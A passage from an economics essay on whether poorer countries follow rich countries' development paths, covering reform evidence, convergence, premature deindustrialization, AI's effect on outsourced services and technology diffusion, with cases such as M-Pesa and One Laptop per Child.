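But countries tend to reform during a crisis, when growth is unusually low, and Pritchett and Summers found that slow growth usually returns to the average within a decade anyway. If the population of the 64 countries was growing by about 2 percent a year, their income per person was falling slightly before they opened to trade. A naive forecast that they would return to the world average of 2 percent per person implies total growth of about 4 percent, close to the 4.4 percent they achieved. Both of Easterly's groups also ended up near 2 percent. Mean reversion could therefore account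 for much of the improvement in the table.

In a stronger test, Easterly compares each country with itself from year to year and removes worldwide changes in growth. In years with inflation above 40 percent, growth per person was 2.7 percentage points lower than in other years, after he accounted for other bad policies. He makes no claim about causes, because a collapse in output can also produce inflation, for instance by reducing tax revenue until the government prints money. His results for less extreme policies were much weaker, which he thinks might support critics who say that reformers cared too much about getting every policy exactly right. He also had no good measure of privatization or deregulation, two of the most disputed reforms.

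Grier and Grier (2021), in *The Washington consensus works*, looked for large and lasting jumps in an index of economic freedom whose parts roughly match the ten reforms. They found 49 such jumps in 141 countries between 1970 and 2015. According to a summary on the website of the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, an American group that campaigns for lower taxes, reform left a country about 10 percent richer after five years and 16 percent richer after ten. That equals about 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year over the decade, though most of the gain came in the first five years.

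This is harder to explain as a rebound from a crisis, because average income in the reforming countries was already rising slowly before they reformed. But the study counts only reforms that lasted, and a finance minister considering reform cannot know whether the next government will keep it. If governments abandon reforms when growth is poor, the sample also leaves out some of the failures. De Long raised a similar objection to Baumol's sixteen countries.

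The libertarian Cato Institute's *Do Market Reforms Cause Growth?* reports similar but slower gains from 30 large reforms, including Poland's after communism and India's in 1991. The effect was close to zero or slightly negative at first, turned positive after three to five years, and kept growing. Brookings' *Washington Consensus Reforms and Economic Performance in Sub-Saharan Africa* describes an even longer delay. In the African countries that adopted reforms, growth per person fell in the 1980s and 1990s and rose notably only after 2000. By then commodity prices were rising and creditors were canceling debts, so the increase cannot be attributed to reform alone. Easterly did control for export prices and civil wars in one version of his test, and most of his results for extreme policies held.

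There is good evidence that ending very high inflation and other extremes helps growth, and moderate evidence that the whole package does.

### Did the forecasts come true?

A reform can raise growth even if the forecast attached to it is wrong. Suppose that a country's income per person would shrink by 1 percent a year without reform, and that reform adds 1.5 percentage points, about what the Griers' estimate implies. Income per person then grows by 0.5 percent a year. If the loan program's forecast was 3 percent, it was 2.5 points too high, even though the reform worked as well as its supporters now estimate. A forecast can also come true when the reform did nothing, for example if a country reaches 3 percent growth because the price of its oil doubled.

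Most IMF programs last between one and four years. If the Cato Institute's schedule is right, most of the gains from reform arrive after the program has ended, and projections of faster growth during the program will usually be too high. But Chari and her co-authors expect the gains to come early, because in Solow's growth model a reform, like a higher investment rate, speeds up growth only for a while. For countries that opened to foreign capital, Henry had earlier calculated the extra growth in the first five years at 2.5 times that of the following 25.

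By Chari's account, a country whose growth has not sped up within five years of reform has probably been a disappointment, whereas by the Cato Institute's it might only be starting to benefit. In the early 1990s most economists expected a return to sustained growth, and for Latin America, Africa and the former communist countries that forecast was wrong for about a decade. Growth improved after 2000, but that does not make forecasts of improvement in the 1990s correct.

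Collier and Dollar's forecast is harder to judge. Poverty fell as they predicted: by the World Bank's measure, the share of the world's people in extreme poverty dropped by far more than half between 1990 and 2015. But much of the decline happened in China and India, whose policies, as Rodrik pointed out, were unorthodox, so it is unclear how much of it came from the predicted cause.

### The return of convergence

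After the lost decades, poor countries on average began to grow faster than rich ones. In *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (2021), Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian dated this change to the mid-1990s. They attributed it mainly to faster growth in developing countries rather than to a slowdown in rich ones, and found that growth had also become steadier. In *Converging to Convergence*, Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You dated convergence to about 2000 and gave more weight to the slowdown in rich countries.

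The catch-up was slow, with Kremer and his colleagues estimating that the income gap closed by about 0.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2015. At that rate, a country with a tenth of rich countries' income would grow about 1.6 percentage points a year faster than they do, and after a century it would still have only about a third of their income. Acemoglu and Molina's objection about country fixed effects concerns why the gap closed, not the fact that poorer countries grew faster on average.

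Chari and her co-authors attribute faster growth in developing countries to reform. Total output in these countries grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1980 to 1993 and by 5.2 percent from 1994 to 2018. They argue that China did not cause the increase, since its own growth slowed slightly, from 9.9 to 9.6 percent. But their average gives large economies more weight, and China became a much larger part of it. If, for example, China made up a tenth of the developing world's output in the first period and a quarter in the second, growth in the other countries would have risen from about 2.6 to 3.7 percent, an increase of 1.1 points, compared with 1.9 for the whole group.

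In the 1990s economists explained the lack of convergence by saying that poor countries had worse policies and institutions, which slowed their growth enough to cancel the advantage of starting behind. Kremer and his colleagues found that policies have since improved almost everywhere. The gap in policies between poor and rich countries is about as wide as before, but it now reduces poor countries' growth much less. Forecasts of growth after 2000 based on the 1990 relationships between policies and growth would have been inaccurate, although the relationships with investment, population growth and schooling held up. A possible explanation is that only extreme policies do serious damage, as Easterly's results suggest, and that most countries with extreme policies have abandoned them.

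Convergence has weakened since Kremer and his colleagues' data ended. In June 2025 the World Bank reported that growth in developing economies had slowed from 6 percent a year in the 2000s to 5 percent in the 2010s and less than 4 percent in the 2020s. Gill, by then the Bank's chief economist, said that outside Asia the developing world was becoming "a development-free zone". In January 2026 the Bank reported that about one in four developing economies still had a lower income per person than in 2019, while nearly all rich economies had passed their own 2019 level.

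India and China still grow faster than the rich countries, so the average person in the developing world is probably still catching up. A test that counts every country equally, as the studies of convergence do, would show less catching up, because many of the countries that have fallen behind are small and poor. A forecaster in 2015 who extended the previous fifteen years of convergence would have been too optimistic about these countries. The pandemic, debt and war all contributed to their falling behind, and some economists also point to the early loss of manufacturing.

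## Manufacturing and outsourced services as steps to higher income

The early loss of manufacturing worries economists because they expect factories to be the middle step in a country's growth. At first most people farm, then many move into factories, and eventually most work in services such as shops, hospitals and banks. Economists call this movement into more productive work structural transformation. They usually forecast that a poor farming country's factories will expand for several decades and that services will take over only once the country is fairly rich.

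### Why economists thought factories were special

Factories can employ large numbers of people with little schooling. Someone who has only farmed can learn to run a sewing machine in a few weeks, and usually produces far more with it than on a small plot. Suppose that 80 farm workers each produce 1 unit a year and 20 factory workers each produce 4, for a total of 160. If 10 farm workers move to the factories, output rises 19 percent, to 190, although nobody has become better at their job. If the same 10 people instead sell snacks on the street and produce 1.2 units each, output rises only to 162.

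Rodrik (2014) compares Vietnam and Kenya in *Why an African Growth Miracle Is Unlikely*. In Vietnam, manufacturing's share of jobs rose by eight percentage points between 1990 and 2008, and workers moving from farming to better jobs, including many in services, accounted for about half of the country's growth. In Kenya, people who left farming mostly went into services that were hardly more productive, so the move added little to growth.

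Factories can also sell abroad. A barber in a poor town earns only what the neighbors can pay, but a small country's shirt factories can double their output without lowering the world price much.

The third advantage is that factories are good at copying foreign methods. Rodrik found that productivity in modern manufacturing catches up with the world's best even in countries with bad policies and weak institutions, closing half of the proportional gap in 40 to 50 years. An industry that starts at a tenth of the best productivity would reach about a third of it in that time. At the pace Kremer and his colleagues estimated for whole economies, the same progress would take a century.

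Rodrik expects a country that industrializes quickly but neglects schools and institutions to grow in spurts, and one that builds good schools and institutions without industrializing to grow slowly. In his data, manufacturing's share of employment in Argentina peaked in 1958, yet the country fell short of Rostow's expectations.

South Korea and Taiwan fit the expected sequence well. In the early 1960s about six in ten South Korean workers farmed and fewer than one in ten worked in factories. The country exported clothing, wigs and plywood, and later steel, ships and electronics. Manufacturing's share of jobs peaked in 1989 at a little over a quarter, then fell as services grew. Taiwan went through the same steps at about the same time. Because both were chosen as successes, however, they are weak evidence that the sequence works for other countries.

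### Smaller peaks at lower incomes

In *Premature Deindustrialization*, Rodrik (2015) tested whether countries that developed later were still following the path, using data on 42 rich and poor countries from about 1950 to the early 2010s. He compared each country with itself over time, accounted for population size, and allowed manufacturing's share to rise and then fall as income grew. He estimated the peak of this curve separately for the years before and after 1990.

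| Typical country, incomes in 1990 dollars | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak share of workers in manufacturing | 21.5% | 18.9% |
| Income per person at that peak | $12,088 | $4,447 |
| Peak share of output from manufacturing | 27.9% | 24.1% |
| Income per person at that peak | $49,021 | $22,026 |

Manufacturing's peak share of jobs fell only slightly, but countries now reach it at little more than a third of the earlier income. A forecaster relying on the older pattern would have expected a country with an income of $4,447 per person to keep moving workers into factories until it reached $12,088. That would take about 25 more years at 4 percent annual growth in income per person, but the typical country did not continue to industrialize.

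Individual countries differ more than these averages. Manufacturing's share of employment peaked at an income per person of around $14,000 in Western European countries such as Britain, Sweden and Italy, and at around $700 in India and many African countries. The share reached more than 30 percent in Britain and Germany, but never rose above the mid-teens in India and many Latin American countries.

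The output figures are less reliable because the peak at an income of $49,021 is an extrapolation. No country in the sample had an income that high before 1990. After 2000, manufacturing's share of employment was on average 11.7 percentage points lower than in a country with the same income and population in the 1950s, while its share of output, adjusted for price changes, was only 3.5 points lower. A larger sample of up to 87 countries, with data from 1970, showed a similar drop in manufacturing's share of employment.

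In the journal version, *Premature deindustrialization* (2016), Rodrik called the decline in manufacturing premature because it comes earlier than it used to and because it may slow growth. He also suspects that it harms democracy. In Western Europe, unions and workers' parties could bargain with the elite for millions of people and reach agreements that lasted. Street traders and small repair shops find it harder to organize. If he is right, countries could become richer without the organized labor that helped earlier democracies last. He calls these arguments no more than hypotheses.

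### Automation and trade

Automation can reduce factory jobs even while factories produce more. Suppose 100 workers make 100 shirts a day, and new machines let each worker make two. Shirts become cheaper, but people buy only 120, so the factory now needs only 60 workers. Rodrik thinks this explains much of the loss of factory jobs in rich countries, where output held up better than employment.

The explanation does not carry over to a small country that trades. Its factories sell at a world price that they cannot influence, and if they become twice as productive, they can sell the extra shirts abroad. Faster progress in its own factories should therefore create factory jobs. Rodrik's model for such a country can be summarized like this:

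change in factories' share of jobs is proportional to: change in the world price of factory goods + productivity growth in factories − productivity growth in the rest of the economy

Suppose productivity grows by 4 percent a year in a country's factories and by 1 percent elsewhere, a lead of 3 points. Factories hire if the world price of their goods, relative to other prices, falls by 2 percent a year, but they lose workers if it falls by 4 percent, even though their productivity is growing much faster than in the rest of the economy. Automation in rich countries and cheap exports from Asia both push the world price down, so a poor country can import deindustrialization.

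Many developing countries built up their factories behind tariffs in the 1950s and 1960s. When they opened their markets, as the Washington Consensus recommended, these factories had to compete with the world's best exporters at home as well as abroad.

The regional pattern supports this account. After allowing for income and population, manufacturing's share of jobs in Latin America was 13 percentage points lower after 2000 than in the 1950s, a larger loss than in the rich countries, while in Asia the share did not fall. Rodrik also divided the 42 countries by whether manufactured goods made up more than 75 percent of their exports. Manufacturing's share of output held steady in the countries above that line and fell by about 12 points in the others. This comparison is somewhat circular, because a country whose factories have done badly is unlikely to export mostly manufactured goods.

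Rodrik also found that low-skilled workers held nearly all the manufacturing jobs lost between 1995 and 2009 in a sample of 40 mostly European countries. This weakens the case for factories, which were supposed to employ such workers.

### Concentration and recovery

Factory work has become rarer in the average country but not in the world as a whole. In 2017 Nobuya Haraguchi and two colleagues reported that manufacturing's share of world employment had hardly changed since 1970, and that factories had moved to a few populous countries. For example, if ten countries of equal size each had 15 factory workers per 100 workers, and one rose to 33 while the other nine fell to 13, the total would stay the same, but nine of the ten would have deindustrialized. Rodrik's estimates cover 42 countries and give China the same weight as any other.

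On this reading, manufacturing can still be a step to higher income, but for fewer countries. A poor country may be able to take that step if it can win business from countries that already manufacture, and this sometimes happens. In 2014 Rodrik wrote that manufacturing's share of employment in Vietnam showed signs of having peaked at 14 percent. By 2020 Vietnam's official labor statistics put the share above 20 percent, as companies looked for alternatives to China.

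Africa may also be recovering. In *A manufacturing renaissance?*, Kruse, Mensah and colleagues (2021) used newer data on 51 economies from 1990 to 2018. They found widespread deindustrialization until the early 2000s, after which manufacturing's share of jobs rose in much of developing Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Rodrik's African data mostly ended in 2010, so they covered only the beginning of this rise. Gaaitzen de Vries, who led the project, told the Development Studies Association (2021) that the results challenge the view that the developing world is deindustrializing.

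However, according to the published version, *A manufacturing (re)naissance?*, most of the growth in African factory jobs seems to have come from unregistered firms. These are often tiny workshops, and few grow into larger registered companies. Rodrik reported that registered firms provided as little as 6 percent of manufacturing jobs in Ethiopia and Senegal. His evidence that factories catch up with the world's best comes from modern, registered manufacturing. The African recovery therefore contradicts the forecast that factory jobs would keep disappearing, but it is much weaker evidence that those jobs will lead to high incomes.

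### Services in place of factories

Some economists hoped that poor countries could skip the factory step and sell services to rich countries. In the 1990s and 2000s, international phone calls and data links became cheap, and companies in the United States and Europe began to hire people abroad to answer customers' calls, process invoices and write software. This work shares with manufacturing the advantage of having customers all over the world.

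India and the Philippines benefited most from outsourced services. In *Automation without Borders*, Betai and Chen (2026) estimate that India has about 36 percent of the world market for outsourced computing and office services and more than four million jobs in the industry. In the Philippines, the industry employs 1.3 million people and produces 7 to 11 percent of national income.

India is a counterexample to the claim that every country must take the steps in the same order. Its economy has grown fast for decades, although manufacturing's share of jobs peaked at about 15 percent. But outsourced services have not provided jobs on the scale that factories did in South Korea. They employ four million people in India, less than 1 percent of the workforce, and more than four in ten Indian workers still farm. In the Philippines, they employ 1.3 million people, less than 3 percent of the workforce.

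Rodrik had warned that computing and finance, though productive and easy to sell abroad, mostly need educated workers, whom poor countries lack. He also argued that most other services either improve slowly or depend on local customers. In Kenya, computing, finance and professional services accounted for 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019 but only 2 percent of jobs, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026).

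### AI and outsourced work

Generative AI that writes text and computer code could shrink or expand this trade. Suppose a company sends customer questions to Manila because answering one costs $1.50 there and $5 in Ohio. If software can answer a question for 20 cents, the low wage in Manila no longer matters. But if the software only helps workers in Manila answer twice as many questions, the cost there falls to about 75 cents, and the company may also send them harder questions that it used to handle in Ohio.

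Forecasts of AI's effect on outsourced services disagree. ITIF's *How Generative AI Is Changing the Global South's IT Services Sector* (2024) predicted that AI would reduce demand for some digital services and raise it for others. IESE's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026) warned that the outsourcing of routine office work to emerging economies could reverse. RIETI's *The Unexpected Consequences of GenAI for Globalization* took the opposite view, arguing that AI helps less skilled workers most and removes language barriers. There is some evidence for the point about language, as international sales on eBay rose by 17.5 percent after the site introduced machine translation.

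The World Bank reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries on one major freelance platform fell by 39 percent in 2025, and it attributes the figure to Betai and Chen. But their slides from January 2026 do not include it, and their data end in December 2024. Betai and Chen estimate that contracts fell by 34 percent for a skill with average exposure to AI. They give the fall in the value of contracts as 43 percent in one place and 53 percent in another, and their regression results fit 43 percent better.

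To get these estimates, Betai and Chen asked an AI model to rate how well generative AI could perform each of more than 2,700 skills. Writing, coding and translation scored near the top, and firefighting and fashion modeling near the bottom. They then compared contracts for high- and low-scoring skills before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The 34 percent fall is therefore relative to a skill that AI cannot perform at all. If contracts for such a skill had grown by 10 percent, contracts for the average skill would have fallen by about 27 percent.

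Freelancers who stayed on the platform got 37 percent fewer contracts, but the average contract paid 41 percent more, so their total earnings did not clearly change. The number of active workers fell by 35 percent, and the top 1 percent of workers took a much larger share of the jobs. These changes make outsourcing less useful as a step in development, since its value depends on how many people it can employ. The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs* reports a similar trend on Upwork, another freelance platform. In 2025 postings fell by 32 percent for writing and 20 percent for translation, and entry-level projects fell from 15 percent of all postings to less than 9 percent.

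The effects of AI probably appear earlier and more strongly on freelance platforms than in the rest of the industry. A client can stop hiring a freelance translator at any time, while a bank with a call center in Manila may be tied to a contract for years.

The overall effect on ordinary jobs in South Asia is smaller, with the World Bank estimating that the arrival of generative AI reduced job postings by 1.6 percent. The drop was larger at multinationals' subsidiaries and suppliers to foreign companies than at local firms. Monthly postings fell by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations where AI can most easily replace workers, and in India entry-level workers suffered most.

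Other studies found no harm, or even a benefit. In a comparison of 84 economies, ChatGPT clearly reduced job postings in rich countries, but the effect elsewhere was small and not statistically significant. Paulo Bastos and Gaurav Nayyar found no measurable effect of AI on American trade in services. Stapleton and O'Kane found in 2021 that AI increased the outsourcing of services by making workers more productive, but their study predates ChatGPT.

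These results conflict less than they seem to, because a large loss in a few occupations can disappear in a national average, especially in countries where few people do office work. The evidence so far supports a forecast of fewer entry-level jobs in outsourced writing, translation and routine coding, but not yet a forecast that the whole industry will collapse. Most of the data are from 2024 or earlier, and AI systems have become far more capable since, so the estimates of job losses may already be too low.

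### How leaders close a step

Countries further ahead in development made both manufacturing and outsourced services harder to use as steps to higher income. They can fill the market, as Asian exporters did in manufacturing, so newcomers have to compete with firms that have decades of experience. They can also change the technology. Companies in rich countries, where labor is expensive, want labor-saving machines, which then reduce the value of poor countries' cheap labor.

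The two ways of closing a step imply different forecasts. A crowded market can reopen when wages rise in the countries that dominate it, as Vietnam's experience suggests. A step is less likely to reopen when a technology does the work for less than the lowest-paid worker, because the technology's cost usually keeps falling. The World Bank warns that this could happen in manufacturing too, if robots learn complex tasks and low wages stop attracting manufacturers.

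Leading countries also create new steps to higher income. A poor country could not take on outsourced services in 1950, when an overseas phone call cost more than most of its workers earned in a day. The cheap communications that later made this possible came largely from rich countries. A forecaster who studied only the history of Britain, or even South Korea, would have had no reason to expect India's software industry.

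## How earlier technologies spread to poorer countries

Economists know a lot about how technologies invented in rich countries have reached poorer ones, because governments and companies have long counted telephones, tractors and tons of steel. Economists can use these records to test the idea that poorer countries will follow the same path as rich ones, only later.

### The S-shaped curve and its ceiling

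A new technology usually spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so a graph of the share of people who have it looks like a stretched letter S. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn among farmers in different American states. The usual formula is:

share of adopters in year t = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × t))

The ceiling is the share that eventually adopts the technology, b sets the speed, and a sets the starting position. With a ceiling of 90 percent, b = 0.4 and a = −4, about 2 percent have it at the start, 11 percent after five years, 45 percent after ten, 79 percent after fifteen and 88 percent after twenty.

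Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, found that mobile phones, personal computers and electric vehicles have followed S-shaped curves. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (World Intellectual Property Organization, 2026), describe two main explanations for this shape. One is that people learn about a technology from those who already have it, so adoption is slow at first, when there are few people to learn from, and slow again at the end, when few are left to persuade. The other is that adopters differ. Large firms, for example, gain enough to buy early, while small ones wait.

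The curve describes past adoption much better than it forecasts future adoption, because early figures give almost no information about the ceiling, which is often the most important thing to know in a poor country. In the example, adoption rises from 1.6 to 3.5 percent in the first two years. A technology that will stop at 30 percent can rise from 1.6 to 3.3 percent in the same time, and no forecaster could tell the two apart.

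Counting adopters also gives a firm with one telephone the same weight as a firm with a hundred. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that technologies no longer follow the S-shaped formula once the measure includes the amount of use. Economists therefore describe each country with two numbers. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in the country. The intensity of use is how widely and how much the country uses the technology after it arrives.

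### How late technologies arrived

Few countries recorded the date of their first telephone or truck, so Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn worked out a way to infer it. The amount of a technology in use grows fast just after it arrives and more slowly later. If two countries are otherwise alike and growth in telephone use is slowing more sharply in one of them, that country probably got telephones more recently. The method needs figures from the early years, and it sometimes gives impossible dates, such as one long before the technology was invented. The researchers discard these estimates, which together with imprecise ones make up about a third of the total.

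Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. In their model, differences in when countries adopted technologies account for at least 25 percent of the variation in income per person between countries.

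In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) reported that lags had been getting shorter throughout the two centuries, so the trend began long before computers or the postwar growth of trade. They found that lags shortened a lot in Japan between the late nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries, and later in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, while these economies were growing quickly. This fits the idea that catching up in technology made them rich, but growth may also have let them afford new machines sooner.

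The World Bank reports that high-income countries began using the steam engine about 80 years before lower-income countries adopted it widely. The gap was about 40 years for electricity and about 20 for computers and the internet. These figures measure the gap between two groups of countries, whereas Comin and Hobijn's 45 years runs from the date of invention.

Three cases are a weak basis for extending the series to predict a gap of 10 years for the next technology, and lags differ greatly from one technology to another. Among the 31 technologies in Fink and her colleagues' estimates, solar power took an average of 56 years to arrive, compared with 14 for the personal computer. They count solar power's lag from 1954, when Bell Labs made the first silicon solar cell, but solar power was too expensive for most uses for decades after that. A long lag can therefore mean that a technology was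 not ready, rather than that countries were slow to adopt it.

In the same estimates, differences between technologies alone explain about 58 percent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries alone explain about 28 percent. Knowing the technology is therefore more useful than knowing the country for forecasting when a technology will reach a country. Together, the two factors leave more than a quarter of the variation unexplained.

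### Arriving sooner but falling further behind

Suppose a leading country and a follower each have 100 workers, and each worker produces 1 unit a day without machines or 2 with a steam engine. All the leader's workers soon use steam engines, so the leader produces 200 units a day. The follower gets steam engines 80 years later, and only half its workers ever use them, so it produces 150. The leader is then about 1.3 times as rich as the follower.

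Next, someone invents the computer, which lets a worker produce 6 units. All the leader's workers use computers, and its output rises to 600. The follower gets computers after only 20 years, sooner than it got any earlier technology, but only 20 of its workers use them. Another 30 stay with steam and 50 still have no machines, so it produces 120 + 60 + 50 = 230 units. The leader is now 2.6 times as rich. A forecaster who looked only at arrival dates would have concluded that the follower was catching up. If half its workers had used computers, it would have produced 350 units, and the leader would have been only 1.7 times as rich.

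History has roughly followed this pattern, according to Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017). They studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average adoption lag of 42 years. They estimated intensity by comparing a country's use of a technology with the size of its economy, so that a country would not get a low figure just because it was poor. The table shows what their trend lines imply for technologies invented in three different years. "Western" is Maddison's group of rich countries, which includes Japan.

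| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag in other countries | Intensity in other countries, compared with Western ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

The difference in lags shrank from 42 years to about 3, while the gap in use grew. The trend in intensity is much less regular than it appears in the table, because the year of invention explains only 11 percent of the variation in intensity outside the West. Intensity may also have fallen once, around 1860, rather than declining steadily, although a steady decline fits the data somewhat better.

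These results only appear to conflict with those of Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, who found that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4 percent a year, fast enough to halve a gap in 17 years. Much of the early gap exists only because some countries started later, and it closes as they move along the curve. Comin and Mestieri measured the gap that remains after accounting for late starts.

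Comin and Mestieri then calculated how much of the growing income gap technology could explain. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, a nearly fourfold increase in the ratio. When they put only the estimated lags and intensities into a growth model, the ratio grew by a factor of 2.95, about 75 percent of the actual increase. Lags mattered most in the nineteenth century, when they accounted for about half of the divergence in the model, and intensity mattered most in the twentieth. If the gap in intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

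The calculation assumes that the 25 technologies are representative of all the others. Comin and Mestieri also did not try to explain why intensity of use diverged. Bad roads, costly credit, taxes on imported machines or political opposition could each produce the same pattern, and each would require different policies.

The model would have done worse as a forecast. In 2000, its non-Western countries are still growing about half a percentage point a year more slowly than its Western ones, and growth rates become roughly equal only by 2100. The model therefore implies that the income gap would keep widening after 2000, but incomes began to converge at about that time.

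Fink and her colleagues found a possible reason for optimism. Among technologies invented before 1990, developing countries lag further behind rich ones in intensity of use the newer the technology is, as Comin and Mestieri had found. Among those invented later, the gap narrows as the technologies get newer. For fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks, intensity in developing countries reaches 135 percent of the rich-country level.

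However, the only technologies in the sample invented after 1990 are three generations of mobile networks, which Fink and her colleagues measured by how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they have a phone. For cellphones and the internet, two older technologies in the same data, average intensity of use is only about 43 percent of the rich-country level. The new result is therefore better evidence that networks reach poor countries quickly than that people there use them as much as people in rich countries do.

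### Why electricity took decades to raise factory output

A general-purpose technology has uses across the whole economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computers are the standard examples. To be useful, such a technology needs complements such as power, skills, data and institutions. A car, for example, is not much use without roads, fuel stations and mechanics.

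The economic historian Paul David used the American factory to show how long a technology's complements can take to develop. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long shafts along the ceilings, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. To keep the shafts short, owners stacked the work on several floors and put the machines that needed the most power closest to the engine. All the shafts turned even if only one machine was in use.

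The first American power stations for the public opened in the early 1880s. Many factory owners who bought electric motors replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, switch them on separately, and move production into cheaper single-story buildings with better light.

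Redesigning factories around electric motors required new buildings, cheap power and engineers who knew how to do it, and owners had little reason to tear down old factories that still made money. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and electricity had little visible economic effect at the time. Their share passed half only around 1920. In the 1920s, manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the previous decade, and David attributed about half of this acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

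Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) note in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that electricity took more than 30 years to get from American cities to farm households. The first mass-market personal computer reached early buyers in 1981, but most American homes did not have a personal computer until about 20 years later. The country that leads in a technology can therefore take decades to use it widely.

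Countries that adopted electric power later had one advantage, since a firm building its first factory in 1930 could copy the new layout without tearing anything down. But many poor countries did not have enough electricity, whereas the leading countries had mostly needed to redesign their factories. A firm in a poor country could copy the machines and the building and still have to wait for a power station.

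Complements may also help explain why intensity differs between technologies. In Comin and Mestieri's data, the average country carries about 72 percent as much rail freight as the Western average, after accounting for the size of its economy and its late start. The figure is 73 percent for mail, but 34 percent for telephones, 27 percent for cars and 24 percent for harvesters. A railway company or post office can build most of what it needs, while a farmer with a harvester depends on other people for fuel, parts and credit. The comparison is only suggestive, because the figures for each technology come from a different set of countries.

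### Mobile phones without landlines

Leapfrogging means adopting a newer technology without first building the older one. If it were common, a fixed order of technologies would be a poor guide to a country's future.

Much of the historical evidence suggests that leapfrogging, in which a country skips an older technology and adopts its successor, is uncommon. Comin and Hobijn found that having adopted the preceding technology was one of the most important factors in how quickly countries adopt a new one, along with education, openness to trade and the type of government. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also found that countries' rankings in technology use are very similar from one technology to the next. A forecaster could therefore do quite well by simply assuming that a country will rank about the same in a new technology as in the old ones.

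Mobile phones are the best-known exception. Sub-Saharan Africa never had more than about two landlines per 100 people, but it now has more than 80 mobile subscriptions per 100. A landline company has to run a wire to every home and bill each customer every month. A mobile company can cover a town from a few masts and sell credit in advance, so it needs far fewer complements. Mobile phones let these countries skip the landline stage, but a gap in use remains because many people in poorer countries have only a basic phone.

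In Kenya, mobile phones became the basis for a further technology. In 2007 the phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, which lets people without a bank account send money by text message. A worker in Nairobi gives cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, who adds it to the worker's phone account. The worker sends the money to a parent's phone, and the parent collects the cash from another agent in the village. Safaricom had first tested the system as a way to repay small loans, but customers found it more useful for sending money to each other.

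In *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (*Science*, 2016), Suri and Jack estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, or 2 percent of the total, out of poverty. They compared families who gained many M-Pesa agents nearby in the early years with families who gained few. Those with better access later consumed more, and the effect was larger in households headed by women. Saving became easier, families coped better with bad luck, and some women left farming for business.

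The comparison was not a randomized trial, and agents might have chosen places that were about to prosper anyway, although Suri and Jack tested for this. Milford Bateman and two colleagues argued in 2019 that the study also left out the many small businesses that fail and the debts that digital lending can bring.

M-Pesa needed complements too, and Safaricom built the most important one, a network of agents, itself. According to *Why Does M-PESA Lift Kenyans Out of Poverty?* from CGAP, a partnership that promotes financial services for the poor, Kenya had 110,000 agents, 40 times the number of cash machines. Safaricom also had most of the country's mobile customers, so users could expect friends and relatives to be on the same system. The central bank had let the company start without a banking license.

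In *Mobile money access lifted two percent of Kenyan households out of poverty* (2016), a press release from MIT, Suri said that she and Jack wanted to do similar research in Uganda, Tanzania and Pakistan to find out whether mobile money's effect on poverty was specific to Kenya.

M-Pesa failed to take hold in several countries. The phone company Vodacom launched it in South Africa in 2010, hoping for 10 million users within three years, but closed it in 2016 with about 76,000 active users. Vodafone gave up on M-Pesa in Romania and Albania in 2017, and in India a few years later. In Tanzania the service started slowly but eventually became very popular.

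M-Pesa worked in Kenya but failed in South Africa. South Africa had many more bank accounts and cash machines, so people there had less to gain from a substitute for banks. It was also harder to persuade enough shops to become agents, and banking rules were stricter. With so few countries to compare, nobody can say how much each factor mattered. But the failure is consistent with the usual argument for leapfrogging, that a country gains most from skipping an older technology when it has little of it. A forecaster who knew only that M-Pesa had worked in Kenya, and that South Africa was richer and had more phones, would have predicted success.

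### One Laptop per Child

One Laptop per Child tried to leapfrog in education. In 2005 Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of MIT's Media Lab, announced a laptop that would cost $100 and let children in poor countries teach themselves and each other. He expected governments to buy it, and estimated that the project could ship up to 150 million laptops a year by the end of 2007. By the middle of 2009 it had distributed only a few hundred thousand in total. The laptop cost nearly twice the promised price, several governments that had shown interest did not place orders, and commercial manufacturers began selling their own cheap laptops.

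Peru became the project's largest customer, buying more than 800,000 laptops, and provided the best test of whether they helped. Julián Cristia and colleagues evaluated the program with a randomized trial in 319 rural primary schools. Schools that received the program had 1.18 computers per student, compared with 0.12 in the others, and their students used computers much more both at school and at home. After about 15 months, these students scored no better in mathematics and language than those in the other schools, though they did slightly better on tests of general reasoning. A separate trial in Lima, which gave randomly chosen children laptops to take home, also found no gain in school achievement.

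Fifteen months may be too short a test, since American factories needed decades to learn how to use electricity. A later study followed 531 rural schools through ten years of official records. It found no significant effect on test scores, primary or secondary completion rates, or university enrollment, and some evidence that students moved up through the grades more slowly. Students became better at using computers, but the earlier gain in general reasoning did not appear. Teachers had received some training, but their digital skills did not improve, and they made little use of the laptops in class.

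## Ladders of AI capability

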